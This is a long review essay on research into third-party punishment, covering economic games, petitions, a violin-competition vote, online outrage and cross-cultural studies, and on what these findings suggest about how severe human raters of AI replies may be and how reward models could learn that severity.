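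The other two studies looked at the people deciding whether to sign a petition. In study 4, participants knew that their evaluator strongly supported the party and the cause. When the evaluator would see their decision, the share who signed rose from 19% to 30% among Democrats and from 15% to 25% among Republicans. In study 3, where the evaluator only leaned towards the party, the rises were smaller (19% to 23% for Democrats and 22% to 27% for Republicans) and not quite significant. A more committed audience probably has more effect, although the two studies had different participants and, for the Democrats, different petitions.

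Some of the people who signed had opened neither article:

| Who decided, and for whom | Nothing visible | Signing visible | Signing and reading visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, mild evaluator | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Republicans, mild evaluator | 14% | 19% | 16% |
| Democrats, committed evaluator | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| Republicans, committed evaluator | 12% | 20% | 19% |

When evaluators could see whether people signed, more people in every group signed without reading, and the increase was significant in all but the first group. More people considered the other side when evaluators could also see whether they had. In study 4, the share who opened an article rose from 41% to 49% among Democrats and from 15% to 28% among Republicans. Signing without reading did not become more common, but it fell significantly in only one of the four groups. Most of the people inclined to sign without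 looking evidently still did, and those who opened an article may not have read it.

These results count against the idea that anonymity makes people harsher, since participants were again milder when nobody could see them. But the evaluators rewarded severity, and the participants seem to have expected them to. Jordan and Kteily did not test an audience that preferred mercy. A platform that checks raters' answers and decides who keeps working is also an audience that controls pay, and its effect presumably depends on which answers raters expect it to reward.

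### Having to give reasons

One older experiment gives some support to the worry. In *Sober Second Thought*, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998) showed people a video clip that was either meant to make them angry or neutral. Then, in what looked like a separate study, the same people judged fictional tort cases, in which someone has caused harm and may have to pay for it. They decided how responsible the defendant was and what punishment to impose. Some participants were anonymous throughout, while others were accountable, which in this line of research means they expected to justify their judgments to someone.

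Watching an infuriating clip affected participants' verdicts, even though the clip had nothing to do with the defendants. Those who had watched it took fewer facts into account, and the angrier they felt, the more they blamed and punished. Accountability made their reasoning more complex and weakened the link between their anger and their verdicts. The results held in four cases that differed in the harm done and in how far the defendant had intended it.

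This experiment is much closer to rating than a game with money is, because the cases were invented and the judges apparently lost nothing by being severe. Raters also work through one item after another, so anger at one prompt could affect the verdict on the next. However, Lerner and colleagues measured how much punishment increased with anger, so a calm anonymous rater may be no harsher than a calm accountable one.

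An audience made people more punitive in the other experiments but restrained them here, probably because the audiences asked for different things. Kurzban's participants only had to reveal a number to observers, and a large one was enough to make them look principled. People who expect questions need reasons that bear on the case, and anger from a film they have just watched isn't a relevant reason. The petition study falls somewhere in between, because people took more care over a decision when evaluators could see how they had reached it.

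Having to give reasons doesn't always help, either. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested the prediction that people who know their audience's view, and have not yet committed to one of their own, will move towards it because that is easiest. If so, a rater who believes the company dislikes leniency could justify severity fluently. Tetlock made a similar point about political leaders in an interview with Government Executive (2017). He said accountability improves judgment only in special forms, such as when people know before deciding that they will have to answer for the decision, and don't know what their audience wants to hear.

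### Severity in secret

Secrecy reduces punishment in these experiments but doesn't end it. In the second experiment with envelopes, 13 of 31 observers gave up money to punish a stranger even though nobody could connect them with the decision.

In Crockett and colleagues' hidden condition, the trustee never learned of the punishment, but the experimenters recorded every choice and paid the punishers accordingly. A rater is in roughly the same position, hidden from the wrongdoer but not from the employer. In some games a computer, not the trustee, decided how much money to return. Observers spent more on secret punishment when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had (p = .035 for the relevant interaction). Observers who only disliked unequal earnings, or enjoyed destroying money, would have punished equally in both cases, so secret punishment was at least partly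 a response to wrongdoing. A few participants also punished trustees who had returned a fair half, and they spent no more on it when the trustee would find out.

Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, try to explain why anyone condemns wrongdoing in private. Condemning a wrong shows others that you can be trusted not to commit it. Other people can usually see what we do, and checking each time takes effort, so it makes sense to behave by default as if they could. Suppose your office collects money for the homeless while you are out of the room. On the way home you see a stranger insult a homeless man, and none of your colleagues will ever hear how you respond. On this account, you are still more likely to tell the stranger off than if you had been there to give, because you have had no better chance to show that you care.

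In seven anonymous online experiments, 8,440 people judged a player who had kept 30 cents instead of giving half to someone else. In most of the experiments, they rated how angry they felt, how much the player deserved punishment and how morally bad the player was. The ratings cost nothing and had no effect on the player, which makes this one of the closest laboratory analogues of rating AI outputs. Half of the participants could also share money with another stranger, which gave them a better way to show good character. They reported less outrage (30 on a scale from 0 to 100) than those who could only condemn the player (35).

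The five-point gap is reliable but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants' beliefs about how punishing would look to others accounted for 61% of the gap in the three experiments that measured them. But Jordan and Rand asked about those beliefs after the outrage ratings, so people who already felt outraged may have exaggerated the benefits of punishing.

If people condemn others in private out of habit, those who don't stop to think should condemn most strongly. Jordan and Rand found this pattern when punishing cost money, but not when people only rated their outrage. The habit explanation therefore has the least support for outrage ratings, which are the closest task to a rater's work. All the outrage ratings were also anonymous, so the experiments can't show whether people would have expressed more or less outrage in public.

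Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, argue instead that people evolved to punish mistreatment of others in self-defence, because for most of human history a person who mistreated someone near you might well mistreat you next. They asked punishers to guess how a selfish player would divide money with them personally, and paid 25 cents for each correct guess. Punishers expected a player who had treated someone else badly to treat them badly too, and the more strongly they expected this, the more they punished. When punishers knew how the player treated them personally, that treatment drove how much they punished.

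If the first explanation is right, a rater's severity should depend on cues about reputation; if the second is right, it should depend on whether the person in the prompt seems threatening, even if a developer made that person up. But neither explanation implies that anonymity itself makes people harsher. At most, they support the worry about raters by explaining why people stay severe when nobody is watching.

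### Pay for each punishment

Raters also differ from these observers in that rating is their job. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) studied what happens when punishers earn money by punishing. One player had $20 and could keep it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then deduct $5 or $10 from the first, and in some rounds received a five-cent bonus for doing so.

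| Punishers | Punished players who kept everything | Punished players who shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 51% | 8% |
| Paid 5 cents per punishment | 72% | 23% |

Even such a small bonus made punishers more willing to punish players who had done nothing wrong. Unpaid punishers punished selfish players about six times as often as fair ones, and paid punishers only about three times as often. Payment therefore made punishment more frequent and less selective. However, Rai's earlier research, which the paper cites, found that material benefits crowd out moralistic punishment, and no one has yet reconciled the two results.

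Most raters earn the same whichever reply they choose, so they resemble the unpaid punishers. Raters resemble the paid punishers when they earn more for one verdict than for the other, as they would if a platform paid a bonus for every harmful reply found or penalized mistakes unevenly. Suppose a platform takes three points from a rater who misses a broken rule and one point from a rater who flags an innocent reply. If the rater thinks there is a probability p that the reply breaks the rule, letting it pass loses 3p points on average and flagging it loses 1 − p. Flagging loses fewer points whenever p exceeds one quarter, so the rater should flag many replies that are probably fine. This severity comes from the pay scheme rather than the rater's morals, but the reward model still learns it.

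Alam and Rai also let the second players choose what sort of punisher they wanted, and told them to aim for the highest earnings. More of them chose a paid punisher (42.5%) than no punisher (33%) or an unpaid one (24.5%). Based on players' behavior in an earlier experiment, however, they could expect to earn less with a paid punisher ($4.87) than with none ($5.84), because players shared less when someone could profit from punishing them. This complicates using public opinion as a baseline for severity. People may sincerely ask for more punishment than is good for them, and a model that matched their wishes would be too harsh by the standard of deterrence.

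### Punishing people who used a language model

The wrongs in these games are mostly acts of selfishness. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, January 2026) reports an experiment in which the targets had broken no rule and taken nothing from anyone. They had counted emojis in five pictures for a bonus of up to £1, and some could press a button to see a language model's correct answer. A second group of 491 people from across the UK then decided whether to spend up to 40 pence to destroy some of the bonus. Each penny spent destroyed five pence.

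They judged only people who had answered every question correctly. On average, they destroyed about 10% of the bonus of someone who had no access to the model and 14% of the bonus of someone who had used it once. The share rose with each further use, to 36% for someone who had used it on all five tasks.

Envy of the target's income is unlikely to explain this, because the people deciding could keep £2.65 in total, while the target would have £2.00 at most. They may have seen the bonus as a reward for effort the target had not made. The more they destroyed, the lazier they tended to judge the target, although Niszczota and Grützner note that people may have adjusted these judgments to fit what they had done. People destroyed slightly more of the bonus when a target merely reported not having used the model (11.5%) than when they could see this for themselves (9.7%).

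Participants differed widely in how much they punished. When the target had relied on the model completely, half of them destroyed 20% of the bonus or less, and a harsher group raised the average to 36%. Participants who often used language models themselves increased their punishment less as the target's use rose. This suggests that a company's choice of raters could affect its ratings on such matters, for example when a student asks a chatbot to write an essay. But Niszczota and Grützner did not vary who would learn of the decisions, so their experiment is evidence of how severely strangers punish online, but not of how anonymity affects punishment.

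### From games to ratings

The most obvious difference between these games and rating is that raters pay nothing to be severe, like anonymous voters outside the laboratory. Even when punishment is free, not everyone punishes. Alam and Rai mention no charge for punishing, and their unpaid punishers still spared selfish players about half the time. The outrage ratings that Jordan and Rand collected were also free to give, and they averaged only about a third of the scale.

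A rater comparing a harsh reply with a mild one also usually has to pick one, even if the preference is slight, whereas an observer in a game who has no strong feelings can keep the money and do nothing. Games may therefore lead researchers to underestimate how often mild punitiveness would appear in ratings, and to overestimate how strongly the people giving those ratings feel.

Laboratory experiments usually make the facts clear, but *Proof Under Reasonable Doubt* (Toribio-Flórez, Saße and Baumert, 2022) tested how doubt affects punishment. Observers saw how much one player gave another, but in some rounds they were told only that the giver had started with between 2 and 10 units, so they couldn't tell whether the split was unfair. In the first study, this doubt reduced the average punishment for unequal splits from 10.8 units to 6.1, and the other studies also found a reduction. Raters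 face both clear and doubtful cases. A confession is fairly clear, but a user's complaint about a colleague gives only one side. The observers may have punished less in doubtful cases because they feared being unfair, or because doubt gave them an excuse to save money, and the studies could not establish which. If the reason was money, doubt would restrain raters less, since they don't pay to punish.

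Raters do not face retaliation, and players in most of these games could not retaliate either, because they were anonymous and never met again. The laboratory results therefore already reflect how people punish without the fear of reprisal present in everyday life.

Harm is much more remote in rating than in these games. An observer who punishes in a game knows that a particular person will go home with less money. A rater's choice takes nothing from the person in the prompt and reaches real users only months later, mixed with thousands of other choices. That should make severity less satisfying for a rater who wants to see a cheat lose out, but it also removes a reason for restraint, since the rater never has to think of anyone reading the harsh reply. None of these experiments varied how remote the harm was, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

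## Punishment observed in everyday life and online

Outside the laboratory, people seldom punish a stranger in person for wronging another stranger, but they often condemn strangers online. Anonymity, the usual explanation, may be only part of the reason, because online commenters also risk little by being harsh, may reach a large audience, and choose when to speak up. Raters share only some of these conditions, so whether they are likely to be as harsh depends on which conditions make people harsh.

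### Votes in a violin competition

Clavien, Tanner and colleagues (2012), in *Choosy Moral Punishers*, staged the final of a violin competition in Swiss classrooms. Experimenters posing as music company representatives asked students to judge two violinists, filmed playing the same passage of Mozart. The students believed their anonymous votes would help decide who won a record deal. One violinist played better by professional standards. Some students heard her professor describe both women's characters in equally positive terms. Others heard that the better player had repeatedly put fellow students' instruments out of tune, or mixed up their scores, just before concerts.

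Clavien, Mersch and Chapuisat (2016), in *No Evidence for Moral Reward and Punishment in an Anonymous Context*, repeated the competition with new students and new stories. In one version, the better violinist had a criminal record for selling drugs and was still selling them. In the other, the weaker violinist was very helpful to her classmates and gave free lessons to poor people. The table shows how each story changed the votes for the woman it described. The brackets give the number of students who heard the story, then the number who heard neutral descriptions.

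| Voters | Sabotage (2012) | Drug dealing (2016) | Unusual generosity (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 37% fewer votes (34, 32) | No significant change (22, 22) | Not tested |
| High school students | No significant change (65, 57) | No significant change (30, 32) | No significant change (32, 32) |
| Trainee police officers | No significant change (54, 55) | No significant change (36, 36) | 25% fewer votes (37, 36) |

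Many of those who spared the saboteur had noticed what she did. In the questionnaire, 39% of the trainee police officers and 44% of the high school students mentioned her behaviour, and most of them said they had chosen to ignore it. Clavien and colleagues suggest that the trainee teachers punished her because keeping order among students would be their job.

The 2016 study found no punishment, which is fairly good evidence about the three groups combined but not about each one separately. Clavien and colleagues calculated a 92% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect in the drug-dealing story, meaning a shift of about 20 to 25 percentage points in the vote. For the generosity story the chance was 88%, but only 52% among the high school students alone. On the same assumptions, a comparison of 22 trainee teachers with 22 others has just under a 40% chance of detecting such an effect. The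 trainee teachers could easily have punished the drug dealer a little without it showing up in the results, though an effect as large as the one in 2012 would have been easier to find.

The police trainees' votes against the generous violinist look like antisocial punishment, but the trainees may also have taken the praise for her character as a hint that she couldn't play very well. The finding is one significant result among several comparisons (p = .017 within the police group), so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

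These votes are more like preference comparisons than a money game is. The judge picks the better of two performances at no cost, and the moral information is incidental to the question of quality. To punish, the judge has to pass over the better performance, just as a punitive rater might have to choose the worse reply. A money game has no performance to judge, and a player who wants to respond to wrongdoing can usually only impose a fine.

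Raters are most like the voters when the wrong is incidental to the request, for example when a user with a drug conviction wants help with a job application. The votes suggest that many raters would ignore the conviction. When the user asks about the wrong itself, as in the motorbike case, a rater can't set it aside. The voters also decided what happened to the wrongdoer, whereas a rater only chooses between two replies to her.

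The order of appearance, which is unrelated to morals, had a bigger influence. In 2016, a violinist got 41% more votes when she appeared second. In 2012, the students who said that character had influenced them had more often seen the saboteur first, so they may have used her misconduct to justify a vote they were already inclined to cast. A developer who asks raters for their reasons could likewise get justifications instead of the actual causes of their ratings.

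### Confronting, gossiping and doing nothing

Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, sent 257 Dutch adults a survey every evening for two weeks. It asked whether anyone had wronged them that day, and whether they had seen or heard of someone wronging another person. Participants said they had told someone else about the offender's behaviour in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. They could report more than one response, so they may have done none of these things in anywhere from zero to 56% of cases. The researchers counted telling someone else as gossip, but some of it may have been a request for advice.

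Victims' odds of confronting the offender were nearly three times those of observers, but observers felt like punishing about as much as victims did. Participants also confronted offenders less and gossiped about them more when the wrong was more serious or the offender had more power than they did. Molho and colleagues take this as a sign that people weigh the risk of retaliation. Raters don't face that risk, so rating is closer to gossip than to confrontation, and how rarely people confront offenders is weak evidence of how severely they judge.

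However, their wish to punish was mild overall. On a scale from 1 to 5, their wish to gossip averaged 2.82, and their wish to shout at or argue with the offender averaged 2.45. These figures include wrongs against the participants themselves.

Pedersen, McAuliffe and colleagues, in *When and why do third parties punish outside of the lab?*, give a better idea of how often observers do nothing. They asked people in the United States and Japan to recall the last time they saw someone attack, insult or mistreat another person, and analysed 1,294 of the answers. They also measured how much observers cared about the victim by asking how much money they would give up so that the victim could have 75 dollars.

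| Observer's concern for the victim | Punished the wrongdoer | Intervened without punishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1–2% | 10–26% |
| Highest on the scale | 2–6% | 29–52% |

These are estimates from a statistical model, and the ranges cover the three samples, two American and one Japanese. Nearly everyone else did nothing during the conflict, though some consoled the victim afterwards. Yet even observers who would give up nothing for either party were moderately angry with the wrongdoer, at about 1.9 to 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 5 by the model's estimate. Rating gives such people a way to act on their anger without getting into a fight.

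Pedersen and colleagues think that laboratory games exaggerate how much people punish, because the experimenter suggests punishment and often offers no alternative except doing nothing. Participants punish less when they can also compensate the victim. Raters can choose only among the replies the model has written. In the motorbike case, the milder reply includes a plan to repay the friend, so a rater who wants to help the victim has a good reason to choose it. If that reply merely excused the cheating, the same rater might choose the harsh one, and the reward model would learn to score harsh replies higher even though the rater mainly wanted the friend repaid.

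### Named and anonymous commenters

In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) found that commenters who showed their names were more aggressive than those who hid them, the opposite of what we would expect if anonymity made people harsh online. They studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website. Everyone who signed had to give the site a name and address but could hide the name from the public, and 29.2% of the commenters did. The researchers measured aggression by counting insults, swearwords and expressions of disgust, using a list of 1,481 words.

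Commenters who showed their names used more of these words. The difference was tiny, about 2% on the researchers' measure, but it also appeared among comments on the same petition. It was larger when the petition was controversial or concerned a scandal in the news, and when the commenter wrote about fairness. Rost and colleagues explain that people who believe they are defending a social norm see no reason to hide, and that a real name gives their criticism more weight.

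The commenters chose whether to show their names, so this comparison can't show how anonymity changes a given person's behavior. Perhaps cautious people both hide their names and avoid swearing. A word count is also a crude measure of punitiveness, since a polite demand for a minister's dismissal would score zero. Better evidence about cause comes from South Korea, which introduced a law in 2007 requiring commenters to verify their real names. According to research that Rost and colleagues cite, the law reduced aggressive comments among some groups of users but not others, so anonymity may matter for certain people. The petition data are still useful because the anonymous commenters, much like raters, were unknown to the public but known to the platform, and they were no harsher than those who showed their names.

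### Low cost and self-selection

About a fifth of the petition comments contained at least one aggressive word, whereas Rost and colleagues cite an earlier study in which at most 4% of bystanders shouted at or insulted people who broke everyday rules. They attribute the difference to how easy it is to be aggressive online, where criticism takes little time and nobody can retaliate. That is plausible, but the commenters had cared enough about an issue to sign a petition and write something, while the bystanders just happened to be there. The Swiss students could also vote against the drug dealer without giving anything up, and they showed no sign of doing so.

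Self-selection alone can make a population look much harsher than it is. *Morality in the anthropocene* (Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, 2024) cites an estimate that 10% of Twitter users write 97% of the political posts. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose these users are harsh 50% of the time and everyone else would be harsh 10% of the time. About 49% of the posts would then be harsh (0.97 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.1). If a company instead assigned the same number of cases to every user, 14% of the verdicts would be harsh (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1). Comment sections are therefore a poor guide to how raters judge.

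Robertson and colleagues also discuss an argument by Bor and Petersen that people are about as hostile online as offline, and that the internet only makes the hostile ones more visible. They reply that this visibility still makes the internet a more hostile place, which may well be true. But if Bor and Petersen are right about individuals, going online doesn't make a person harsher, and raters should be about as punitive when rating as they are elsewhere.

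Readers may also overestimate how angry commenters are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote particular messages. Other people who read the messages consistently thought the writers had been more outraged than the writers themselves reported. Harsh language online is therefore weak evidence of a strong wish to punish, though a language model trained on such text could still learn the tone before any rater is involved.

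### Likes, shares and an audience

Online audiences also reward people for expressing outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software trained to recognise moral outrage to examine 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares, they posted about 2 to 3% more outrage the next day. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

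To test whether the feedback was the cause, the researchers built an imitation of Twitter for 120 participants. Each participant first scrolled through 12 tweets, which were either mostly outraged or all neutral. Then, in each of 30 rounds, they chose one of two political tweets to post and saw how many likes it got. They were told to collect as many likes as possible, and outraged tweets usually got more. In the first round, participants tended to choose the kind of tweet they had just been reading. Over the following rounds, both groups chose outraged tweets more often.

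In a second experiment with another 120 people, participants who started with a neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them. People can therefore learn from feedback to express less outrage as well as more. All the participants were trying to win likes, so the experiments show how people learn what an audience wants, but they don't show that participants became angrier.

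*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analyzed more than 2.7 million posts on Facebook and Twitter and found that language about political opponents predicted sharing far better than moral and emotional language did. Some of what looks like moralistic punishment online may therefore be partisan hostility rather than a response to wrongdoing, and raters have less occasion to express that hostility when a prompt isn't about politics.

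Condemnation can also spread. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* raises the possibility that a few people who strongly condemn someone draw in onlookers, until the punishment exceeds what would be best. Raters who work alone don't see others condemning a reply, so if many of them judge it harshly, they probably reached that view separately or took it from the same instructions.

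### Judging assigned cases

Raters don't choose which wrongs to judge, and their verdicts get no likes or shares, so two of the main pressures towards harshness online are missing. Assigning cases also brings in the opinions of people who would never have commented online. These are reasons to expect raters to be milder than online commenters, but their verdicts could still be harsher than public opinion or their own considered views.

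Raters may still learn from another kind of feedback. The task in the Twitter experiments was much like a preference comparison, because participants chose freely between two texts. A platform that scores raters' answers could teach them its preferences as the likes did, and the sample answers in its instructions could work like the first 12 tweets.

The number of cases could matter too, since a rater can read about dozens of wrongs in a day, while a passer-by might see one bad quarrel in a month. Robertson and colleagues describe two opposing effects of heavy exposure. People who often find what they are looking for begin to report it when it isn't there, which could lead a rater to see wrongdoing in innocent requests. But people who repeatedly read about the same wrong come to think it less unethical. Studies of voters, witnesses and commenters can't show which effect is stronger in raters,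 because none of those people judged wrongdoing for hours at a time as paid work.

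## Differences in punishment between societies

Most of the people in these experiments and surveys lived in the United States or Western Europe, whereas many raters live in countries such as India and Nigeria. If societies differ in how severely they judge wrongdoing, raters in one society could be too harsh or too lenient by the standards of users in another, and a model could learn the raters' severity and apply it to those users.

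### One game in many societies

For *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich, McElreath and colleagues ran the same games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents, including foragers, herders, farmers and city workers. In 12 of these populations, people played the third-party punishment game anonymously and only once. One player divided a day's local wage with another while an observer held half a day's wage. The observer could give up a fifth of that money to take three times as much from the player who made the division.

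In every society, more people punished smaller gifts. Overall, two-thirds of the observers paid to punish someone who gave nothing. The share was only about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, but over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming peoples in Kenya. Age, sex, education and wealth explained little of this difference. Membership of a society accounted for 38% of the variation in the smallest gift people would leave unpunished, so people within the same society also disagreed considerably.

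Henrich and colleagues found that more punitive societies were also more generous. If the smallest gift that people would leave unpunished was ten percentage points higher in one society than in another, its members gave away about two to three points more when dividing money with no threat of punishment. A correlation across a dozen societies can't show that punishment makes people generous, but it suggests that a punitive group of raters isn't necessarily spiteful.

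Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2008), in *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies*, compared the same results with the size of each society.

| Society | People in a typical camp, village or town | Average smallest gift that went unpunished (% of the money) |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33 | 6 |
| Shuar, Ecuador | 100 | 19 |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 104 | 5 |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 215 | 10 |
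| Tsimane, Bolivia | 230 | 4 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 242 | 31 |
| Isanga, Tanzania | 1,500 | 31 |
| Sanquianga, Colombia | 1,900 | 24 |
| Samburu, Kenya | 2,000 | 19 |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 3,067 | 33 |
| Gusii, Kenya | 3,580 | 41 |
| Accra, Ghana | 2,000,000 | 26 |

Larger societies generally punished more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Marlowe and colleagues think this is because people in large societies often deal with strangers whose reputations they don't know, so cheating is more tempting and harder to monitor. The Au and the Shuar punished more than their size would predict, which the researchers attribute to recent warfare. They may be right, but 12 societies are too few to test this. Accra, by far the largest place in the table, ranks only fifth in punishment. The trend is mostly a difference between villages of a few hundred people and everywhere else, so it does little to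 predict how raters in India would differ from raters in the United States.

### Anonymous games and village life

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby was wary of reading too much into these games because our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew each other, so he argued they would rarely or never have punished anyone anonymously (Jarrett, 2006, *Was altruism borne out of a universal willingness to punish?*). He was objecting to conclusions about evolution, but the same doubt applies to comparisons between living societies. A Hadza man who doesn't spend money to punish in the game might still scold a stingy neighbour. Some players may also have misunderstood the game. When Marlowe excluded several Hadza who probably had, the smallest unpunished gift fell from 6% to zero, which means the rest punished nobody for stinginess.

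This objection matters less for raters, because they do judge strangers anonymously. The game is a reasonable model of some parts of their job, even though it is a poor model of life in a Hadza camp.

Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026), in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, studied 60 mostly nonindustrial societies through anthropologists' writings rather than games. They searched a database of ethnographies for passages about offences, sanctions and justice, and found 15,380. At least two trained coders then read each of 3,961 randomly chosen passages and recorded whether anyone had punished an offender, and on whose behalf. The coders counted any penalty imposed for an offence, from ridicule to execution. A society counted as having a type of punishment only if two coders agreed that it appeared in at least two passages.

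By this measure, 94% of the societies had third-party punishment, while 67% had retaliation by victims. Marlowe and colleagues had concluded that third-party punishment was not a human universal, but their games measured how many individuals would pay to punish a stranger, whereas Garfield and colleagues looked for any punishment by someone other than the victim, including by courts and police. A village could fine every thief even if few of its members would spend their own money to punish one in secret.

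The coders found third-party punishment in 37% of the passages and retaliation by victims in only 3%, but these figures don't show how often people punish. The search terms selected passages about offences and sanctions, and ethnographers are more likely to write about a public trial than about a private snub.

The form of punishment varied with how a society was organised. In societies with more specialised occupations and more political integration, victims retaliated less and punishment on behalf of the whole community was somewhat more common. Community size had no clear association with community punishment after controlling for these features. Population may therefore have predicted punishment in the games partly because larger societies have more developed institutions. Where kinship organised more of social life, people punished more on behalf of relatives, though this association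 was uncertain. Among the Saramaka of Suriname, for example, a man whose wife has committed adultery may turn to her lineage, which can authorise a beating or help him get a payment, though some kin groups prefer to do nothing.

Garfield and colleagues found that most community punishment was collective and that individuals seldom acted on their own initiative. A rater who condemns a stranger alone and unseen is acting in a way that appears unusual in the ethnographic record.

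### Punishing people who cooperate

Societies also differ in whom they punish. Herrmann and colleagues tested 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, in anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 tokens and could put some into a shared project. Each token in the project paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total and the contributor lost a net 0.6. The students then saw what the others had contributed and could pay one token to deduct three from any of them.

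The cities differed only slightly in how hard students punished people who had contributed less than they had (p = .059). They differed much more in antisocial punishment, defined here as punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was most severe in Muscat and mildest in Boston. Two groups of raters could likewise be equally hard on thieves but disagree about whether to mock an employee who works unpaid overtime, and comparing their average severity might not reveal this.

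Some antisocial punishment may have been meant to help the group do better, as when a student who contributed five tokens punished another who had also contributed five. Revenge probably explains more of it, because students who had been punished in one round did more of it in the next. Raters have nobody to take revenge on, so antisocial punishment should be less common in ratings than in this game.

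In Boston, the average contribution was 18 tokens when students could punish and 9.3 when they couldn't. In Athens, it was 5.7 with punishment and 6.4 without. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China had relatively little antisocial punishment despite scoring poorly on measures of democracy, so the pattern isn't simply a divide between democracies and autocracies.

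### Approving of punishment

These games measure willingness to punish, but a rater only chooses between replies, which is closer to approving of punishment by someone else.

In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people to rate how appropriate it would be to respond to bad behaviour by making an angry remark to the offender, avoiding the offender in future, talking to someone else about the offender, or doing nothing. Some scenarios were everyday ones, such as someone listening to music through headphones at a funeral. Another was an animation, which *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* describes in more detail. Four coloured triangles take turns collecting circles from a shared pile, until the purple one grabs all the rest.

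People in 31 of 57 countries rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response to an offence, and people in the other 26 preferred an angry remark. Most of the offences studied were minor, and people in every country approved less of doing nothing when the offence was more serious.

In the survey, countries that were more accepting of physical confrontation were also more accepting of avoiding the offender, but less accepting of gossip. Richer countries were more accepting of gossip and less accepting of physical confrontation. Eriksson and colleagues adjusted each person's answers for a tendency to give high or low ratings throughout. This makes the answers easier to compare, but it hides any tendency of a whole country to approve of every sanction, so the survey can show which sanctions a country prefers but not how punitive it is overall.

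This matters for raters because a harsh reply can contain several sanctions. The condemning reply in the motorbike case contains an angry remark and also says that everyone the two men know should hear about the cheating. Raters in one country might object mainly to the insult and raters in another mainly to the publicity, but their choices would look the same.

Approval is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. People said they used a sanction more in countries where they approved of it more, but the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.60.

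What people are told about punishment may also matter. *A universal human psychological response*, from ASU News, describes an experiment in six countries in which children aged 4 to 14 watched a video of an adult telling them whom it was good to punish. In four of the countries, children were more likely to punish selfish choices than generous ones, a pattern that emerged by about age nine or ten. In those countries, telling children to punish selfishness had more effect than telling them to punish generosity. A company's instructions might similarly change how severely raters punish more easily than whom they think deserves punishment. But adults who are paid to follow instructions may be more willing than children to go along with either kind of instruction.

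### Where raters live

Companies have published little about where their raters live. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, gives figures for two early projects. In 2022, OpenAI used 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 53% were based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Anthropic's raters that year all lived in the United States. The survey found no such information for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later models. The passages it quotes from Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention data work platforms but no countries.

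Even a full list of the raters' countries wouldn't show whose values they represent. OpenAI chose its contractors partly because they agreed with its own researchers about sensitive content, so they can't have been typical of people in Southeast Asia.

Raters' countries differ between more recent published datasets. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected comparisons for the chip company Nvidia from over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of how well AI systems use computers, 56% of the annotators came from India and 24% from Nigeria, with the rest from Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) used 61 people to judge solutions to moral dilemmas, and 56 of them came from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or South Africa. The location of a company's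 coders is therefore a poor guide to who judges its moral questions.

Raters in these projects also tend to have degrees, but hiring graduates everywhere probably wouldn't remove national differences. Although graduates in Lagos and London may be more alike than Nigerians and Britons in general, Eriksson and colleagues found that students and non-students in the same country differed much less than countries did.

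### National differences in rating

None of these datasets compares raters' punitiveness across countries. The closest recent evidence is about what people find offensive or harmful. That is related to punitiveness, but a rater can find a remark deeply offensive and still want a gentle reply to the person who made it.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety in several countries and languages, has annotators rate whether a reply is safe separately from whether it is culturally appropriate, since a harmless reply can still be rude by local standards. Agreement between annotators varied with language as well as place. Korean annotators scored above 0.9 for English prompts but only about 0.5 for Korean ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A company that tested its Korean raters in English could therefore greatly overestimate how much they agree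 about replies in Korean.

People from the same region often disagree too. In *Mind the Gesture* (2025), annotators judged whether hand gestures were offensive in their own part of the world, and their agreement on the same scale was just 0.39. In *GENDIS* (2026), a set of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, three annotators from each country labeled that country's comments. Being from the same country should help them understand the comments, but three people can't establish how severely people in a country judge.

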